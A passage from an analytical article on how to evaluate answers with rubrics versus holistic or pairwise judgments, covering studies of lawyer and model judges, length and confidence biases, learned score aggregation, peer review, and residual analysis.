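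When GPT-5.4 was the judge, the way the scores were combined also mattered. Between the lowest and highest quality levels, average positive points rose from 9.4 to 10.3, but deductions also rose, from 1.9 to 3.0. Removing the deductions raised the share of tasks in which excellent answers outscored intermediate ones from 37% to 83%, compared with an increase from 57% to 63% for the lawyers' scores.

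### What the JudgmentBench result can't separate

The intended order of quality is not fully neutral. To check that the levels differed, Yang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 choose between pairs of whole answers. It preferred excellent to good answers 69 times out of 100, and good to intermediate ones 67 times. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience also reviewed the methods for creating the levels. But the main numerical check used the same kind of judgment that later won, so it could have favored differences that are easy to see when comparing whole answers.

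Length was one such difference, since the answer from the higher level was longer in 99.3% of pairs. The lawyers matched the intended order in only 66.9% of pairs, so they weren't simply picking the longer answer. To test how much length mattered, Yang and colleagues regenerated the weaker answer in 300 pairs so that it became the longer one. The share of these pairs in which the lawyers preferred the excellent answer fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

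The average of the two figures is 57.0%, with an uncertainty range of about 51% to 63%. It estimates how often the excellent answer would win if length favored neither answer, assuming that being longer helps it as much as being shorter hurts it. The rubrics' figure of 54.2% is close, but it comes from the original pairs, where length may also have helped the better answers earn points. Length isn't necessarily a bias here, because a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions. The regenerated answers may also have improved when the model had more space.

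The experiment also changes two things at once. Lawyers using the rubric judged parts of one answer, while lawyers making choices judged two answers as wholes:

| | One answer at a time | Two answers side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Judged as a whole | Not tested | 66.9% |
| Judged by criteria | 54.2% | Not tested |

The advantage could come from judging answers as a whole or from comparing two answers. Lawyers could test the two missing combinations by giving single answers an overall score and by choosing the better of two answers on each criterion. If overall scores for single answers did no better than 54%, the benefit would come from comparison, and a rubric designer could get it by having raters apply the criteria to two answers side by side.

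Yang and colleagues suggest that overall judgment may also capture qualities that experienced lawyers recognize but can't easily list. If that were the main reason for its advantage, the most experienced lawyers should benefit most. But the seven lawyers with at least 20 years' experience had the smallest advantage from choices over rubrics (55.7% versus 50.6%). This is weak evidence because the group is so small, but it fits the explanation that comparing is easier.

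The result extends to model judges. All eight that the researchers tested recovered the intended order better by choosing than by scoring on a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, was right in 89.0% of its choices and 46.5% of its rubric comparisons.

### Which side should a judge split?

Splitting a judgment into parts can help or hurt, even when the form of the verdict stays the same. In *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, Zhang (2026) had model judges label an answer as supported, partially supported or unsupported by a reference answer. One judge split the answer into claims and checked each against the reference. A second split the reference into claims and checked whether the answer covered them. A third judged the answer as a whole.

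The table shows the accuracy of these methods on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions whose full answers have several parts:

| Model | Splits the answer | Judges the whole | Splits the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.5% | 81.0% | – |

Judging the answer as a whole scored 7 to 16 points higher than splitting the answer into claims, but 12 to 21 points lower than splitting the reference. This is because Zhang made the partially supported answers from only the first half of the material that a full answer needs. Every claim in such an answer can be correct, so a judge that checks the claims one by one finds nothing wrong, while a judge that goes through the reference notices that the second half is missing. On TruthfulQA, where the bad answers state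 common misconceptions, splitting the answer was at least as accurate as judging it as a whole for all four models.

Changing the standard reversed the ASQA result. Zhang relabeled 60 answers by hand and accepted nine that were correct but incomplete. One gave the date when the states ratified the Thirteenth Amendment, while the reference also covered its passage. Under the new labels, splitting the answer beat judging the whole for all three models tested, and splitting the reference came last. The lead was only one or two answers out of 60, and one person wrote the labels, possibly after seeing the verdicts. The reason for the reversal is clear, though. When omissions no longer count as errors, the judge that is best at finding them loses the most accuracy.

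Most rubrics work like the split reference. They list what a good answer should contain, so they can reveal missing content but may not reveal a false statement that no criterion mentions. To catch both, a designer also needs to check the answer's own claims. Zhang's combined method, which split both the reference and the answer, did worse on ASQA than splitting the reference alone and used more text, so putting both checks into one request may not be the best approach.

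The judge that assessed each response as a whole also had a short rubric that named correctness, completeness, unsupported detail and resistance to stylistic bias. The experiment therefore compares ways of using instructions and doesn't test overall judgment without criteria.

### Blind spots in overall scores

Overall judgments can give too little weight to errors that are hard to see. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowdworkers rate 900 texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Another group marked whether each text contained any of ten types of error. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicted the overall scores from the errors.

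Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the user's material lowered it much less. People may not have noticed the factual errors, so the smaller effect doesn't necessarily mean they didn't mind them. The crowdworkers who marked errors also agreed less about factual errors (0.64) than about refusals (0.94), and mistakes in their marks would make factual errors look less important than they were.

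In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues instructed models to write either assertively or cautiously. They then carefully checked 300 examples themselves for each type of error. Crowdworkers missed some factual errors, and missed more when the text was assertive. Assertiveness also correlated at 0.68 with overall quality, although this may be because good answers sounded more confident.

The crowdworkers who missed these errors were answering a separate yes-or-no question about facts, so splitting quality into parts didn't stop a confident style from misleading them. Splitting would help only if whoever rated factual accuracy checked the claims against sources.

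The models in that study are now several generations old, but more recent evidence shows that surface features still correlate with overall judgments. The length experiment in JudgmentBench involved professional lawyers and a 2026 model. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska, 2026) found that people's overall scores for American school essays had a correlation of 0.71 with word count. In two other datasets, where people scored separate traits, the correlations were 0.37 and 0.18. The essays in those two datasets were written by learners of English, however, so the difference may be due to the writers rather than the scoring method.

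In the same study, the best model judge, Llama 3.1 70B, agreed with people at 0.60 on the overall scores, where 1 is perfect agreement. Its best results on separate traits averaged 0.32 in one dataset and 0.41 in the other. This doesn't show that an overall score is better than a sum, because Kucia and colleagues didn't add up the trait scores, and errors in separate scores can partly cancel in a total.

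Much of the disagreement in the first of those datasets was also systematic. The model scored grammar about one point lower than people did on a five-point scale, and a developer could correct that gap with a small set of human scores. Detailed rubric text raised agreement on overall scores from 0.53 to 0.60 but lowered it on both sets of traits. All the models in the study are old, so newer ones may not have this difficulty with long instructions.

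### Giving a judge the list but not the formula

Gunjal and colleagues found that implicit aggregation, in which a judge reads all the criteria and gives one score, produced the strongest models overall. They describe fixed weighted sums as easier to control but sometimes "brittle". In a separate ablation, removing the importance labels from the rubrics raised the trained model's HealthBench score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%, so the weighting may not have helped much.

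The criteria themselves did help. The table shows HealthBench scores after training with different kinds of overall rating:

| What the judge saw besides the answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Only the prompt | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| A rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| A rubric that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

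HealthBench adds up points from a rubric, so it favors models trained with similar rubrics. GPQA-Diamond is a better test because its multiple-choice science questions have right answers and don't need a rubric. Models trained with implicit aggregation did modestly better on it, scoring up to 7% higher, in relative terms, than models trained with a rating from the prompt alone.

Two medical studies described earlier, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* and the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, also favor implicit aggregation when length or appropriateness counts. But these experiments change both how the score is calculated and how the judge reads the criteria, which it sees together when it gives one score but usually checks one at a time when its verdicts are added up. In a cleaner comparison, the judge would check every criterion separately in both versions, and the verdicts would then be either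 added up or given back to the judge for an overall score.

### Learning how people combine criteria

Another hybrid keeps the separate scores but learns from people's overall judgments how to combine them. *LLM-Rubric* (Hashemi, Eisner and colleagues, 2024) did this for conversations between users and a technical-support chatbot. A language model answered eight questions about each conversation, such as whether the chatbot was concise and cited suitable sources, plus one about the user's overall satisfaction. A small neural network then used these answers to predict a particular human judge's rating of the user's satisfaction, from 1 to 4.

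The network has some parameters that all judges share and others that are specific to each judge. It can therefore learn that one person cares more about citations and that another rarely gives a 4. Hashemi and colleagues trained it on 741 ratings of artificial conversations and tested it on 223 real ones:

| Prediction | Typical error | Correlation with people's scores |
|---|---|---|
| The same average score every time | 0.82 | – |
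| The language model's own overall score | 0.90 | 0.14 |
| That score, adjusted for each judge | 0.78 | 0.21 |
| All nine answers, without judge-specific parameters | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| All nine answers, adjusted for each judge | 0.42 | 0.35 |

GPT-3.5's overall score was less accurate than guessing the average every time. Adding the eight specific questions nearly halved the adjusted error. This is good evidence for splitting quality into separate questions when the judge is as weak as GPT-3.5, but current models may benefit less.

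The errors and correlations in the table are hard to reconcile. If both cover the same pooled ratings, an error of 0.42 against a baseline of 0.82 implies a correlation of at least 0.86, far above the reported 0.35. Hashemi and colleagues may have calculated the correlation separately for each judge and averaged the results. In that case, much of the low error would come from accounting for how generous each judge is, which doesn't help to tell good conversations from bad ones.

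Learning each judge's preferences suits a product that serves different people. At a scientific conference, however, a paper's acceptance shouldn't depend on which reviewers it gets. Noothigattu, Shah and Procaccia (2018), in *Loss Functions, Axioms, and Peer Review*, describe a few reviewers rejecting a very novel paper because they value extensive experiments far more than the community does. They propose learning one mapping from criteria scores to recommendations for the whole community, and they applied this method to reviews from IJCAI 2017, an AI conference.

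The method looks for the mapping *f* that best fits all the recommendations. If reviewer *i* gives paper *a* the criteria scores *x<sub>ia</sub>* and the recommendation *y<sub>ia</sub>*, one way to measure the misfit is

$$\sum_{i}\sum_{a}\left|y_{ia}-f(x_{ia})\right|$$

Minimizing absolute differences limits the influence of extreme reviewers. Suppose three reviewers give the same criteria scores but recommend 4, 6 and 7 out of 10. The median, 6, minimizes the total absolute difference from their recommendations. If the last reviewer exaggerates and recommends 10, the median stays at 6, but the average rises from 5.7 to 6.7.

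Noothigattu and colleagues chose the measure of misfit that meets conditions from social choice theory, the study of how groups combine preferences. According to *No Agreement Without Loss* (2022), which questions how they formulated these conditions, there are three. If all reviewers make the same recommendation, the result should match it. A paper with better recommendations should not get a worse result. Reviewers should gain nothing by misreporting their views.

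A learned mapping doesn't have to be a weighted sum, so it can make clarity worth more in a correct answer than in a wrong one. But *No Agreement Without Loss* describes each reviewer's mapping as one in which a higher criterion score never lowers the recommendation. Such a mapping couldn't represent the painkiller example, where clarity makes a wrong answer worse. Any learned mapping also has to give two papers with the same criterion scores the same result, even if every reviewer sees that one is better for a reason no criterion covers.

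### Studying what the dimensions fail to predict

The residual is the difference between an overall score and the score that the dimensions predict. It can show where a rubric is incomplete or where overall judgments are biased, but it also contains noise. The residual can be large. Jeremy Berg, a former NIH institute director, reported that the best weighted sum of reviewers' criterion scores correlated at 0.78 with their overall scores, which leaves 39% of the variance unexplained. Some of the model judges that Feuer and colleagues tested left even more unexplained.

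A researcher can investigate the residual in five steps:

1. Have different people give the overall scores and the dimension scores. If one person gives both, a halo effect can hide part of the residual.
2. Fit a formula that allows dimensions to interact, and calculate the residuals on answers that played no part in the fitting. Otherwise, a poor formula may look like a missing dimension.
3. Have several people give overall scores to the same answers, and see whether their residuals agree.
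4. Look for features that go with large residuals, such as length, confidence or tone, and read the answers with the largest ones.
5. Change one of those features while keeping the content the same, and see whether the overall score changes.

Agreement in the third step helps separate noise from the rest of the residual. Suppose the dimensions explain 60% of the variance in overall scores, and two people's residuals correlate at 0.3. The shared part of the residual is then 0.4 × 0.3, or 12% of the variance, and this is the part to search for a missing dimension. The other 28% is noise or personal taste.

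A shared residual can still be a bias, because people may all like the same irrelevant feature. Suppose two support answers give the same instructions, but raters prefer the one that apologizes for the inconvenience. The preference is a bias if users with an urgent problem follow the instructions equally well and don't care about the apology, but if the apology makes frustrated users more willing to try the instructions, the rubric has left something out. The scores are identical in both cases, so the researcher needs evidence of how the answers affect users.

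Where an outcome exists, the researcher can also test whether the residual is worth keeping. Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, asked when a formula that imitates an expert predicts better than the expert. Let *R* be the correlation between the expert's overall scores and the formula's predictions of them. If *v<sub>m</sub>* is the formula's correlation with the outcome and *v<sub>e</sub>* is the residual's, the expert does better only if

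$$\frac{v_e}{v_m}>\sqrt{\frac{1-R}{1+R}}$$

With *R* at 0.78, the expert predicts at least as well as the formula only if the residual is at least 35% as good a predictor as the formula. Below that level, the expert's inconsistency reduces accuracy more than any extra insight improves it. The residual may still contain something useful, which the researcher could turn into a new criterion.

Overall scores can be unfair even when the residual shows no bias. In *NIH peer review*, Erosheva, Grant and colleagues (2020) found that criterion scores completely accounted for racial disparities in overall scores for grant applications. Reviewers therefore added no further disparity when they combined the criteria, but the criterion scores could have been biased. Similarly, if a confident tone makes raters overlook factual errors in AI answers, it raises both the accuracy score and the overall score,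 so the bias doesn't appear in the residual.
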